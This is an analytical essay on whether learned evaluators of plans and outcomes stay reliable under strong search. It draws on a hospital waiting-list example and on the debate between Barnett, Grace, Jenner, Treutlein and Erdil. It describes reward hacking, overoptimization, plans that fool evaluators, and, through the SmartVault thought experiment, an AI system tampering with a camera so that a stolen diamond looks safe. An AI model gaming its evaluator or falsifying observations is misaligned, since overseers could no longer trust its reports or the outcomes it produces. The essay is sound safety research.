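# Learned evaluators of plans and real-world outcomes under strong search: what has been tested and what has not

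## Learned evaluators and the setting that has not been tested

A learned evaluator is a model trained to score an answer, a plan or an outcome. Developers use one when they cannot write the scoring rule as a program. A chess engine does not need one, because anyone can read the result off the board. An assistant that drafts letters has no such result, and neither does an agent, which is a language model that takes actions through software tools as well as replying. The measure of success used to train these systems often comes from another model. A reward model learns from people's preferences, typically from pairs of answers in which a person marked the better one, and outputs a number. A judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade, often against a list of criteria.

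*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposed splitting the problem in two, with a reward model that learns from a user's feedback what to achieve and an agent that learns by trial and error how to achieve it. The proposal rests on two explicit assumptions: that a model can learn a user's intentions accurately enough, and that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. Language models have since become good at telling what a person wants from an ordinary request, and some people argue from this that specifying human intent is easier than once feared. Most of the evidence comes from short texts, in settings where nobody searched hard for ways to exploit the model.

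### Selecting candidates and supplying reward

People use evaluators in two ways. The first is selection, in which a system produces several candidates, the evaluator scores each, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. With n candidates, this is called best-of-n. Selection doesn't change the model that wrote the candidates, so it can only return something the model might have written anyway.

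In training, the evaluator's score serves as the reward. The model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) makes many attempts, the evaluator scores each one, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. After enough rounds, the evaluator and its mistakes have partly shaped the policy.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, used language models as evaluators for both selection and training, with the aim of producing a model that writes good research plans. For each of several thousand published papers, one language model wrote up to three exercises, each with a research goal, a rubric (a list of things a good plan must contain) and a reference solution. A second model scored the exercises and selected the best. During training, a copy of the policy from before training graded each new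 plan against ten rubric items, and the share of items the plan satisfied counted toward its reward. Grading was easier than planning because only the copy had access to the rubric. The copy was also frozen, meaning that it was not updated while the policy trained against it.

### Four things to score in a hospital

Suppose a hospital's managers ask an agent to cut waiting times. They want ill people to get treatment sooner and care to stay as good as it is, though they may not think to mention the quality of care. An evaluator could score four things here, and it can go wrong in a different way with each.

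A learned evaluator could score a model's written answers. For example, someone asks the model whether a hospital may shorten its queue by discharging patients early, and a judge grades the reply. The judge may get the ethics wrong, or favour a long reply over a sound one. But even a flawless judge would be grading only the reply, which does not commit the model to any action. The same model could answer well and then discharge patients early if it were put in charge of the bed schedule.

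A learned evaluator could score a plan, which describes actions before anyone carries them out. Suppose the agent submits a forty-step plan that includes opening a Saturday clinic, moving minor procedures out of the operating theatres, and reviewing every waiting-list entry older than a year. The evaluator has to infer what would happen if these steps were carried out. It may approve a Saturday clinic for which the hospital has no nurses. It may also fail to flag "review every entry", which could mean telephoning the patients or deleting their entries. Vague steps are a risk specific to plans, because their meaning is settled only when somebody acts on them.

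When an evaluator scores a predicted outcome, the agent or a separate forecasting model has already inferred what the plan would lead to. The forecast might be that, a year from now, the hospital's typical wait has fallen by seven weeks and readmissions are flat. The evaluator only has to rate how good that outcome would be. Its rating can be correct for the outcome described and still be useless, because the forecast was wrong or left out the patients who gave up and went elsewhere.

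An observed outcome is what sensors or logs record, or people report, after the plan has run. Scoring it requires no guesses about the future, but it introduces measurement errors, including errors that the agent caused. Leike and colleagues say that an agent might tamper with, among other things, the observations that feed a reward model. They also point out that feedback on behaviour arrives after the outcome, so it cannot prevent the first instance of a harm.

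The observed outcome is different from ground truth, the result that people want the evaluator to track, measured independently of the evaluator, though the two are easily confused. For the hospital, ground truth is how long ill people went without care and how they fared. The length of the waiting list is the observed outcome, and it measures this only indirectly. English statistics illustrate how the two can differ. Watson and Fisher (2025), in *Why is the planned care waiting list coming down*, found that in May 2025 English hospitals completed only 86 cases for every 100 new referrals, yet the list shrank by 29,814 from the month before. It could shrink because other cases left it without a reported completion, an average of 244,578 a month over two financial years. Some were duplicates, and some were patients whose treatment the hospital recorded too late to count. Watson and Fisher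 could not tell from public data how many there were of each.

None of this proves that anyone was cheating. According to NHS England's *Derived unreported removals* (2026), unreported removals made up 14% of all removals since 2021, down from 17% before the pandemic, and at least 73% of those in 2025 were linked to some outpatient or inpatient activity. Still, the UK's Office for Statistics Regulation, replying in 2026 to a complaint about the figures, agreed that they do not clearly separate patients who were treated from those who were removed untreated, and do not identify who later rejoins the list. An evaluator given only the length of the list could not tell whether a hospital had shortened it by treating patients or by removing them untreated.

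### Search, pressure and overoptimization

Search is any process that produces many candidates, or adjusts a policy, to get a higher score. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning are both search. Optimization pressure is how far search moves the selected output from what the system would have produced without it. Keeping the better of two plans applies very little pressure, while a long training run can apply a great deal.

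The amount of search matters because of a selection effect. Every evaluator overrates some candidates. If the hospital's agent writes ten plans, the top-scoring one is probably among the better ones, because gross overrating is rare and unlikely to occur in so few plans. If the agent writes a million, the evaluator may badly overrate a few, and a search for high scores will return those. Training also favors such plans, because a policy that happens to produce one is rewarded for it and then produces more like it.

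The result can be overoptimization, in which the evaluator's score keeps rising while ground truth stops improving or falls. How much pressure a given evaluator withstands before that point has to be measured, and experimenters have plotted this for models that grade text. An early demonstration, which Leike and colleagues reproduce from work by Ibarz and others, used Atari video games. The experimenters froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent from scratch against it. The reward model's score rose while the actual game score, which the agent never received, fell sharply. Games suit this test because their true score is easy to read. The same literature also includes successes, mostly where the reward model kept learning alongside the agent, so that a person could spot a loophole and correct it.

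Something similar happens in hospitals, where no learned evaluator is involved. In 2009 New Zealand's government told hospitals that 95% of emergency patients must be admitted, discharged or transferred within six hours. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) examined the records of four hospitals. In one, the share of patients meeting the target rose from 55.5% to 97.8% in under four years. Part of the improvement in such figures was real, and part came from staff stopping the clock early or moving patients to short-stay units to avoid a breach. There are signs of this in the recorded times. Among patients with a recorded stay of 360 to 369 minutes, about one in ten should have a stay of exactly 360, but at one hospital the share reached 24%.

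The case is useful here because gaming grew after the target had already yielded its real benefits. It grew as hospitals added short-stay units to put people in, and nobody independently verified the recorded times. Stopping the clock is what machine-learning researchers would call reward hacking, behaviour that earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to reward. The parallel is limited because managers under political pressure search differently from gradient descent, and they knew what the target was for.

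### The four conditions

Four conditions define the setting in question.

1. **Strong search.** The system generates a very large number of candidates, or trains at length against the evaluator, so that the result differs markedly from what it would have produced unaided.
2. **Long plans.** The plan has many steps over weeks or months, and later steps depend on how earlier ones turned out.
3. **Real consequences.** Someone carries the plan out in a world that nobody can reset. In a simulation, as Leike and colleagues note, the worst case is that one stops the program and starts again.
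4. **Errors that are slow or costly to discover.** Ground truth arrives late, or takes expensive work to establish. A patient whose referral vanished in March may turn up with advanced disease the following winter.

The conditions interact. Strong search is less worrying where checking takes little effort, because a checker can reject the overrated candidates. Delay matters less where search is weak, because the selected plan is then close to what the system would ordinarily propose, and people have some experience with such plans. Familiar uses of evaluators meet only some of the conditions.

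| Case | Strong search | Long plans | Real consequences | Errors slow or costly to discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat question about ethics | No, usually a single reply | No | Few, unless someone acts on the reply | Seldom; a reader can object at once |
| Maths answer graded by a judge | Possible, in training | No | No | No; answers are easy to check |
| Research plan graded by a rubric | Yes, in training | Partly; a short text about long work | No, if nobody carries it out | Yes |
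| Agent running a business for a year | Weak; a few runs per model | Yes | Only outside simulation | Slow; costly only outside simulation |

Goel and colleagues (third row) say that the ideal test of a research plan is to carry it out, but that this is too slow and expensive for training. They relied on expert opinion instead: over 225 hours of assessment, machine-learning researchers preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's for 70% of the goals. Goel and colleagues also saw a small effect of optimization pressure. In early experiments the plans grew much longer, because a longer plan is more likely to touch each rubric item and because judges tend to favour length, so they strictly limited the length of the final text. *PaperGym* (2026) continues this work, again with rubrics as reward, and takes the question and the grading criteria from separate parts of each paper so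 that one does not give away the other.

The benchmarks in the business row began in 2025 with Vending-Bench, which put a model in charge of one simulated vending machine for roughly two thousand messages, according to *E-Commerce Bench* (2026). Its successor covers a simulated year with adversarial suppliers and averages five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models a simulated startup to run for a year, with three runs each, and only three models consistently ended with more money than they began with. In *CEO-Bench* (2026), which lasts 500 simulated days, every model finished below a simple rule-based program.

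These simulations have long horizons and mistakes that compound, but a program computes the final score, which is a cash balance, so there is no learned evaluator for the agent to exploit. A cash balance is also much simpler than what the hospital's managers want. *Business Arena* (2026) describes a trade-off in this kind of work between realism and ease of evaluation: real markets have hidden state and no single correct course of action against which to grade a decision, while a simplified market loses much of what makes business hard.

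A few trials have moved from simulation to real businesses. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, called testing the vending results in the physical world the logical next step, and worked with Andon Labs, the creators of Vending-Bench, on a real vending business in its San Francisco office. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) reports that the business lost money at first and that staff goaded the agent into steep discounts. Andon Labs has since signed a three-year lease on a shop in the same city and given a Claude-based agent $100,000, a credit card and two human employees to manage. The shop opened in April 2026, so it has not yet run for a year. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) reports that by August the agent had decided to fire an employee. That decision has real consequences, but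 it came from an agent running a single shop, not from a search over thousands of candidate plans.

Researchers have studied parts of the setting, from the Atari experiment of 2018 to the research plans and business trials of 2025 and 2026, but they have not tested strong search, a learned evaluator and real consequences together. Goel and colleagues had strong search and a learned evaluator, but nobody carried out the plans. The shop has real consequences but little search. In the hospital, a test of the combination would train an agent for a long time against an evaluator of plans, and managers would then carry out the winning plan with actual patients. A year or more later, people with no stake in the score would check how long those patients waited and what became of them.

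## The case that language models' grasp of intent will carry over

Nobody has run the hospital test, so people who expect it to go well reason from what language models already do with text. Their argument answers an older worry that goals are hard to specify, which writers on AI risk illustrated for years with stories about literal-minded servants. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote about someone whose mother is inside a burning building. The person wishes for her to be farther from the building's centre, and a genie throws her out of it. Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares used a story from the film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse orders an enchanted broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Both instructions left out things the speaker cared about, and a complete list of such things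 would be very long.

### A function that scores outcomes

Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, claimed that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made part of this problem look much easier. He distinguished a system's understanding of what people value, which is of limited use to them if the system lies about what it knows or stays silent, from an explicit function that the system gives them. This function would take any outcome and return how good it is, fairly accurately matching the judgements of ordinary people. He called obtaining such a function value identification. It would be a learned evaluator of outcomes, and developers could connect it to whatever system does the optimizing.

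He then argued that GPT-4 comes close to supplying a value function. It generally gives reasonable answers to ethical questions and does what people meant by an instruction rather than what they literally said. He concluded that it can tell good outcomes from bad ones, in a form people can read, about as well as an average person, "albeit in a text format". He expected models that also handle images and other media to remove the restriction to text soon. Developers could then ask a model whether an outcome is good or bad and use its answer as an adequate value function.

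He uses "adequate" to mean about as good as human judgement. Some critics want a much higher standard for a system with great power over the world. He answers that the burning-building story never required that standard. The story depends on judgements the person making the wish would make, and any ordinary person can see that it is better for the mother to be carried out safely than thrown from a window. He also asked his critics whether a very moral and intelligent human who became godlike would destroy the world too.

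One critic objected that a program could just as well telephone a random person and ask what is good, and nobody thinks that would help much. Optimists reply mainly that a model can answer millions of such questions, quickly and cheaply enough to supply feedback throughout a training run, which no panel of people could do.

The hospital example supports part of Barnett's argument. If someone tells a current model that a hospital cut its typical wait by seven weeks by deleting 900 patients from the waiting list, the model will almost certainly call this a bad outcome, although nobody wrote a rule about deleting patients. A hand-written scoring rule would have needed that rule and many others. But Barnett's evidence was his own experience of talking to GPT-4. He took no measurements, though he offered to bet on the prediction.

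### What Barnett does not claim

He claims that MIRI's researchers had treated two things as hard, writing down the right objective and getting a system to pursue it, and that the first now looks easier. The researchers reject this account of their views. He does not claim that MIRI expected AI to misunderstand human values, and he warns readers of this at the top of the essay. He also does not claim that GPT-4 cares about the values it reports. He treats whether a system will act on what it knows as a separate problem and leaves it open.

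Another participant in the discussion then described how the proposal might work. Developers would train an agent on all sorts of tasks, asking a future model whether the immediate results were good or bad and using its answers as reward. They would assume that some separate method gives the agent the goal they intended. Barnett replied, with caveats, that this was basically his proposal and that he thought it more likely than not to work to his satisfaction, as a route to safe AI of roughly human ability. He did not claim that the value function would remain reliable under unlimited search. For systems well beyond human ability, he said, people would still need better methods of supervision, partly because a human-level specification of values might have odd bugs that appear under extreme optimization.

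The words "immediate results" also matter for long plans, where harm may come months later. Even a reward model with excellent values could reward the deletion of referrals if it graded only the results visible at the end of the week.

A year later Barnett wrote that he regretted his careless wording but had not changed his mind about the content. Restating one of his main points, he said that around 2015 AI safety theorists commonly expected a general AI to take its goal literally and pursue it to the logical extreme, whereas current models usually do what the user meant. This claim is easier to check than the original, but it is about how a model follows instructions, while the 2023 essay is about scoring outcomes. A model could follow instructions sensibly and still be a poor judge of long-term plans.

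### Faces and noses

A model whose judgement matches people's on ordinary cases still makes some errors, and the optimistic case depends on what kind they are. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, discusses Yudkowsky's claim that value is fragile, meaning that if a description of what people want omits just one component, the future that best fits it may be nearly worthless. In Yudkowsky's example, a system that left out boredom might prefer to repeat one perfect moment forever.

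Grace replies that one could call faces fragile in the same way, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a typical face. Yet image generators that learn from photographs don't leave out noses. She shows eight faces from a face-generating website and says she did not cherry-pick them. Almost none of the site's faces are blatantly abnormal, she says, though she once saw one made of neon green goo. Somebody who writes down human values from memory may forget boredom, much as a child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose. She suspects that writing values down this way was closer to the plan when Yudkowsky wrote in 2009. A model that learns from a large amount of data makes smaller errors, and his examples are little evidence about those.

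She then asks how small the errors have to be. She uses *d* for the distance between the human goals that training is meant to instil and the goals the system ends up with. She thinks *d* need not be zero, because people's values differ even after long reflection, and one person's reflection might lead to any of several different sets of values. In her view, a future decided by an AI whose values fell within the human range would be no worse, in expectation, than one decided by some other human. Training on a finite number of examples increases *d*, though more data can help. Training might also produce a system that only pretends to share the goal, in which case *d* could be almost anything. She thinks *d* is plausibly very small if developers avoid that. She also says she can't describe a set of values that would be catastrophic yet close enough to human values for training to produce it.

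I find the argument convincing about gross omissions. 

This argument is weaker about rare errors, because a single measure of distance doesn't show where the errors are. Suppose an evaluator agrees with experienced clinicians about 999 of every 1,000 hospital forecasts and badly overrates the other one. Its average error is tiny, and it judges a randomly picked forecast very well. Whether it is good enough for the hospital depends on how the system picks forecasts, since a search for the highest rating could select the overrated one.

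### Sampling instead of maximizing

Readers who discussed Grace's essay drew attention to how face generators pick. The website she used runs on a pair of networks trained together, a generator that turns random numbers into images and a discriminator that learns to tell those images from photographs. Visitors see only what the generator produces. It samples, which means that it draws images roughly as often as similar ones occur in the training data, and nobody asks it for the most face-like image possible. (Critics reply that a system searching for the best plan resembles exactly that request.)

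Diffusion models, which have since replaced this design for many purposes, start from random noise and remove it over many steps. Using more computation for these steps gives a cleaner picture, still of a face. One reader also set a generator's random inputs to zero, their most probable value, and got a normal face.

The optimists infer that a system can use a lot of computation without applying much optimization pressure. A planner might do this by learning what plans competent managers write and how those plans turn out, then drawing from the ones that tend to go well.

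Suppose that one draft in 10,000 is a disaster to which the evaluator gives its highest score. If the system writes a million drafts and keeps the top one, about 100 will be disasters, and it will almost certainly return one of them. If it instead picks at random from the better-scoring half, the chance of a disaster is about 1 in 5,000, however many drafts it writes. The drawback is that the hospital gets a decent, ordinary plan, and perhaps not the exceptional one the managers hoped for.

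One of the readers who defended sampling noted that when a separate scoring model steers a diffusion model that generates plans, stronger steering yields plans that score higher and look less realistic. So sampling offers protection only while the score has limited influence, and somebody has to decide how much.

Grace argues that if systems that come close to pure maximization cause bad side effects, customers will prefer more restrained ones that achieve much of what they want. She adds that the market will probably still favour more maximization than is good for society, because some of the harm falls on people other than the customers. In the hospital, it would fall on the patients missing from the list, while the managers would benefit from the improved figures.

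### Statements from 2025 and 2026

More recent versions of the optimistic view rely on experience with newer models. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) responds to a book in which Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to evolution. They argue that evolution selected humans for reproduction but produced creatures who love ice cream, so developers can't predict what a trained AI will want. Barnett and his co-authors answer that "you do get what you train for". Evolution can act only on the genome, they write, which contains nothing an organism learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every parameter directly. They think upbringing is a better comparison. Someone raised where everybody considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably come to think so too.

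If Barnett and colleagues are right, a reward model trained on people's judgements should learn something close to those judgements. They also dismiss the strange behaviour that models show under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training, because they argue that nobody has grounds to expect future AIs to work in environments that select their inputs adversarially. That argument is plausible for an assistant that answers questions from hospital staff, but it does not cover an evaluator under strong search, because the search selects the evaluator's inputs by how highly it scores them. They do list reward hacking among the most plausible future risks, since current systems already do it, and they expect developers to fix such problems over successive versions.

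*Alignment will happen by default*, an essay from about November 2025, addresses search more directly. It disputes the classic story that optimization pressure on an imperfect measure leads an AI to value things that humans don't. It points out that models have become better at following developers' intent as developers have applied more reinforcement learning. This is relevant because reinforcement learning is a form of search. But developers watch for failures and correct them before and after release, so the behaviour of the finished models is weak evidence of how a frozen evaluator would have fared under the same pressure.

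*Alignment is proven tractable* (2026) is the most recent of these statements and the most cautious. It argues that people can now convey their intent to a computer, which they could not do ten years ago. A language model learns what "happiness" means from how people use the word, and further training gets it to act on such meanings. The essay cites InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with human feedback. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, so size alone had not made the larger model good at doing what users wanted.

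The same essay lists four parts of the alignment problem: choosing values, loading them into a model, keeping them from being erased, and ensuring they give acceptable results across very many situations or over a very long time. According to the essay, the most progress has been in loading. It describes present language models as the easiest version of the problem, because a model has to stay aligned only for the short time before its context resets. This claim is much weaker than the claim that good judgement will carry over to a year-long plan, and it implies only that researchers now have something they can test.

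### What has to be true for long plans

The evidence from text concerns outcomes that somebody has described, usually a person who isn't trying to get a high score. A description of a long plan's outcome has to come from a forecast, which may be wrong or incomplete.

Even with complete forecasts, the optimists' view needs a further assumption. Let *U(x)* be how good an outcome *x* really is, and *V(x)* the evaluator's score for it. Barnett's conversations with GPT-4 and Grace's faces both suggest that the gap between *V(x)* and *U(x)* is usually small for ordinary outcomes. Search returns the *x* with the highest *V(x)* it can find. The optimists have to assume that the gap is also small for outcomes that a search produced because they score well, and not only for outcomes that people describe.

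How much proponents have to assume depends on how the planner searches. If it samples from ordinary good plans, they need to assume only that the evaluator rarely overrates a plan seriously, but if it maximizes the score over everything it can reach, they have to assume that no badly overrated outcome within reach outscores the good ones.

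## The case that search will find where the evaluator is wrong

Critics of the optimistic view mostly grant that a learned evaluator can be accurate about ordinary outcomes, but they object that a system searching for high scores won't stay among them. Jenner and Treutlein (2022) made this objection in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, seven weeks after Grace published her essay. They began by conceding to Grace that some small differences between what people value and what a system has learned to value are harmless, though this depends on what "small" means.

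### When small errors are harmless

As before, let *U(x)* be the true value of an outcome and *V(x)* the evaluator's score for it. Assume that the two never differ by more than *e*, for any outcome at all. Call the truly best outcome within reach *a*, and the outcome with the highest score *b*. Then

*U(b)* ≥ *V(b)* − *e* ≥ *V(a)* − *e* ≥ *U(a)* − 2*e*

The first inequality holds because the evaluator overrates *b* by at most *e*. The second holds because *b* has the highest score, and the third because the evaluator underrates *a* by at most *e*. So a system that picks the highest-scoring option does at most 2*e* worse than the best available option.

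On a scale from 0 to 100, with *e* equal to 3, a hospital whose best available plan is worth 90 will get one worth at least 84. It loses the full 6 points if the evaluator scores both the best plan and a plan worth 84 at 87, and the system breaks the tie in favor of the worse plan. The proof doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so the same guarantee holds whether the system searches ten plans or a trillion.

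Jenner and Treutlein say that Grace's reassuring examples, such as differences between people's values, are closer to this harmless case. But *e* is the largest error on any plan, and testing randomly chosen plans gives little information about it. If an evaluator is badly wrong about one plan in 10,000, someone who checks 1,000 random plans has a 90% chance of finding no bad errors. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the tester must check about 30,000 plans, and in the hospital each check means carrying out a plan and waiting a year or more.

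Ege Erdil, who later wrote the 2025 essay with Barnett and Besiroglu, disliked Grace's use of a single number for the distance between two sets of values. In a recorded conversation in 2022 with Ronny Fernandez, who found Grace's essay more persuasive, he said that any two sets of values that differ materially will disagree a lot about some possible world. Fernandez suggested avoiding this problem by defining the distance as what one person would lose, by their own values, if the universe were the other's favourite instead of their own. They agreed that the distance between the two of them would then be very large. People who agree about nearly everything they encounter can still be far apart by this measure, which is the relevant one for a system that maximizes.

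### One plan in 10,000

Jenner and Treutlein worry about an evaluator that is nearly perfect on simple cases, such as situations people easily understand, but completely wrong on some others. Its *e* is so large that the 2*e* bound gives no useful guarantee. The amount of harm depends on how hard the system searches.

In the earlier case, one in 10,000 of the hospital agent's drafts is a disastrous plan that the evaluator wrongly rates as good. The chance that *n* independent drafts include at least one such plan is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^*n*. If these plans outscore all the good ones, best-of-n returns a disastrous plan whenever the drafts include one.

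More drafts also help, because the best honest plan gets better. To compare the two effects, we can assume that the quality of honest plans follows a bell curve, measured in standard deviations above the average, and that the evaluator rates those plans correctly. We can also assume that a plan that fools the evaluator has a true quality of −10 on the same scale.

| Drafts | Chance of at least one fooling plan | Average quality of the best honest plan | Average quality of the plan chosen |
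|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 1.0% | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 3.9 | −4.9 |

Going from 1,000 drafts to 10,000 improves the best honest plan by about 0.6 and raises the chance of a disaster from 9.5% to 63%. The winning plan's true quality peaks at a few hundred drafts and then falls, while its score keeps rising. Researchers have measured this effect, called overoptimization, in language models. However, the rate of one in 10,000 and the value of −10 are invented, and the pattern depends on two assumptions that can be false.

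The formula assumes that the drafts are independent, but drafts that one model writes for one hospital tend to share their flaws. In the extreme case, every draft for one hospital in 10,000 fools the evaluator and no draft for any other hospital does. The chance of a disaster at a given hospital is then 0.01% however many drafts the agent writes, so the formula greatly overstates the danger. Guided search can make the formula understate the danger. If plans that partly fool the evaluator score slightly above average, reinforcement learning can move toward them step by step until it reaches one that fools the evaluator completely, and this may take far fewer attempts than drawing plans blindly.

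The other assumption is that fooling plans outscore good ones. If fooling plans score 80 and the best honest plans reach 95, extra search helps, because each new draft makes it more likely that an honest plan gets the top score. A ceiling on the score also limits how often search returns a fooling plan. With a ten-item rubric like the one Goel and colleagues used, many plans can earn full marks. If one honest plan in 100 does so, and the system picks at random among the top scorers, it returns a fooling plan at most about 1% of the time, even with a million drafts. However, the scores then no longer separate very good plans from exceptional ones.

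### Why hard goals lead to unfamiliar plans

In the example above, plans that fool the evaluator are equally common whatever the managers ask for. Jenner and Treutlein argue that harder goals push a system toward plans unlike any that people have tried. A system can drive a car across town without doing anything odd. But if humanity currently can't reach a goal, they write, a system that reliably reaches it must "almost tautologically" find new and strange routes. They expect most of these routes to contain steps that look like acquiring resources or manipulating people.

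They also apply this to a system that only suggests plans for people to carry out, because the people and the system are then pursuing the goal together. Competition can also make a goal harder to achieve. In their example, a political party may need only well-placed advertisements to win an election, until the other side also has an AI placing advertisements.

The claim about what most new routes contain is hard to assess, since nobody has a list of them. Jenner and Treutlein support it by citing the unintended side effects that training already produces. They concede that their view of the hardest goals, such as permanently preventing anyone from building a dangerous AI, rests on fuzzy intuitions. But the case against the evaluator needs only the weaker claim that it would have to judge new routes without relevant examples. For example, managers know several ways to cut a hospital's waits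 by a tenth, and an evaluator can learn from records of how those went, but nobody has a record of how to cut waits by nine-tenths on the same budget.

### The tampered camera

Better judgement might reduce errors of this sort, but it doesn't help when the evaluator's input leaves out the fact that matters. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center, illustrates this with an imaginary building called the SmartVault, which protects a diamond from thieves.

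The building has many moving parts, and its owners don't know how to operate them all, so they hand control to an AI. A learned predictor takes the camera's view of the room and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera would record if the system carried them out. People rate some of these predicted videos, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. This second model is a learned evaluator of predicted outcomes. The system then searches over many action sequences and carries out the one whose predicted video the evaluator rates highest.

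Many of the sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might stop a thief. Another might let the thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it, or put a fake on the pedestal. If the two videos are identical, the evaluator must give them the same score. On a scale where a safe diamond is worth 100 and a stolen one 0, any shared score is wrong by at least 50 for one of them. So *e* is at least 50 and 2*e* is at least 100, which is the whole scale. An evaluator with perfect judgment would do no better, because its only input is the video.

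Barnett's evidence doesn't cover this case. If a model's input states that a hospital cut its waits by deleting 900 patients from the waiting list, the model will judge the deletion to be wrong. The SmartVault's evaluator never receives the equivalent statement, so it is like a hospital evaluator whose only input is the length of the list. Jenner and Treutlein consider this kind of failure much more important than slight mistakes from too little data. They think even a perfect model of what people would say when comparing two options would be unsafe to optimize, because people can compare only what they see.

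Christiano and colleagues favour adding more sensors, including cameras that watch other cameras, but don't want to rely on them. A sufficiently sophisticated plan might defeat every sensor, and the researchers think it is dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. They would rather use the predictor's internal computations. To predict correctly what a tampered camera will show, the predictor must in some way represent the tampering. So they propose training an additional part, the reporter, to use those computations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

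Training the reporter raises a problem similar to the original one. People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, such as when a weak AI operates the building and any tampering is obvious. Two different kinds of reporter fit those answers equally well. The "direct translator" converts the predictor's picture of events into human terms, while the "human simulator" answers with what a person would conclude from the video. A table in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* compares them. Both answer "yes" when the diamond is on the pedestal. When the diamond is missing but the video shows it there, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator still answers "yes".

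One suggested fix was to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since a human simulator gives the same answer for different realities. But a reporter could satisfy that rule by randomizing its answers. If the people who label the training data ever make mistakes, the problem gets worse, because the human simulator reproduces those mistakes and so fits the data better than the honest reporter does.

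The SmartVault is a thought experiment, and Christiano and colleagues treat it as one. They look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so for them a single plausible way to fail is enough to reject a method. They also say that it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce, and that an honest one is plausible at first sight. So the example establishes that good ratings on understood cases are compatible with total failure on others, and leaves open how often real training ends that way. (Researchers have since built datasets with deliberately tampered measurements to study this.)

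### Recognizing faces and recognizing good plans

Grace's comparison with faces looks weaker in light of the SmartVault. Fernandez explained why in a conversation with Erdil, crediting Erdil with the idea. People recognize human faces almost perfectly, so it is very hard to make an image that everyone takes for a face but that isn't one. A plan, however, can easily look good to everyone and still be bad. A planner that learns to satisfy human judges may therefore have learned only to make plans that look good, even though a face generator that learns to satisfy them has learned to make faces.

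A reader of Fernandez's comment objected that people aren't perfect at recognizing faces either, and wasn't sure that the distinction mattered. But the reader agreed that people are far better at recognizing faces than good worlds, and agree with one another far more about faces. That difference in degree is enough for Erdil's purpose, because it makes a face generator's errors visible. Anyone can count the bad faces among a thousand generated ones in an afternoon, but no one can do the same with a thousand hospital plans.

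Fernandez proposed a more cautious evaluator, which would give a high score only to a world that people are very confident is good, and a low score whenever they are unsure or disagree. This would rule out many strange plans. Erdil answered that a system could still make proposals that people would confidently misjudge. For example, a viewer who sees the diamond on its pedestal in the SmartVault's video has no reason for doubt, so penalizing uncertainty would not protect against this kind of deception.

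They also disagreed about what error rate would be acceptable. Fernandez said he would feel pretty happy if one run of a powerful system in a million went wrong, since he had been expecting most runs to end badly. Erdil would not be happy with that rate, because people would run many such systems on many decisions and a rare error would eventually occur. If 200 hospitals each left 1,000 decisions a day to an agent, an error rate of one in a million would produce a serious mistake every five days. A mistake with faces does no harm, and developers can correct the model afterwards. Erdil argued that an average error rate doesn't limit the damage when a single mistake can do great harm.

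### The most face-like image

Nate Soares replied to Grace more briefly, on Twitter. He expected that if a system searched for the image with the highest possible score for being a face, the result would look nothing like a face. He asked to be told when such an image looks human.

The optimists replied that Soares had misunderstood image generators, which sample images rather than maximize a score. They asked why anyone should care which image would get the highest score from the discriminator that a face generator trains against, since nobody uses the discriminator to find that image. One of them added that exactly maximizing the response of a person's own face-detecting brain cells would probably produce a monstrous picture too, yet people manage well enough with those cells.

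Critics accepted the description of image generators but denied that it helped. They argued that people want an evaluator of plans in order to select plans with it, so what matters is how it behaves on the plans it scores highest. One critic gave the example of trying to get a very good essay. The essay that a model of human essays rates most probable is a single word, or the same word repeated if the score is corrected for length. The critic argued that getting an excellent essay requires something that can distinguish excellent essays from those that only seem excellent.

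The two sides nearly agreed about what happens when a search finds whatever the evaluator scores highest. Jenner and Treutlein state that the image a discriminator scores highest is not a face. Erdil said that when experimenters freeze the discriminator and keep training the generator against it, the generator finds some defect in the discriminator and produces images that are obviously wrong to a person. He also recalled a talk about protein design in which researchers had trained a classifier to predict a useful property, then searched for the protein with the highest prediction, and got garbage. These are recollections and general statements, and one critic who predicted a monstrous image admitted not having tried it. But the optimists also said that optimizing for a discriminator alone works badly, and they proposed combining it with a generator that keeps the results realistic.

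The remaining disagreement was about what is lost by staying realistic. The critics said the combination works by giving up quality for typicality, which is fine for faces because people want a typical face. One critic predicted that if developers trained a diffusion model on every kind of image except faces and then used a classifier to steer it toward faces, getting good faces would be very hard or impossible. The optimists answered that developers can improve the evaluator and the planner together, and that a planner retrained on its own results will gradually learn to do new things, as people do.

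The critics have the better argument about plans beyond human performance. A face generator has seen many examples from the distribution it draws from, as Jenner and Treutlein point out, but there are no examples of superhuman plans. Something else has to guide the system toward such plans, and in the designs under discussion that is the evaluator's score.

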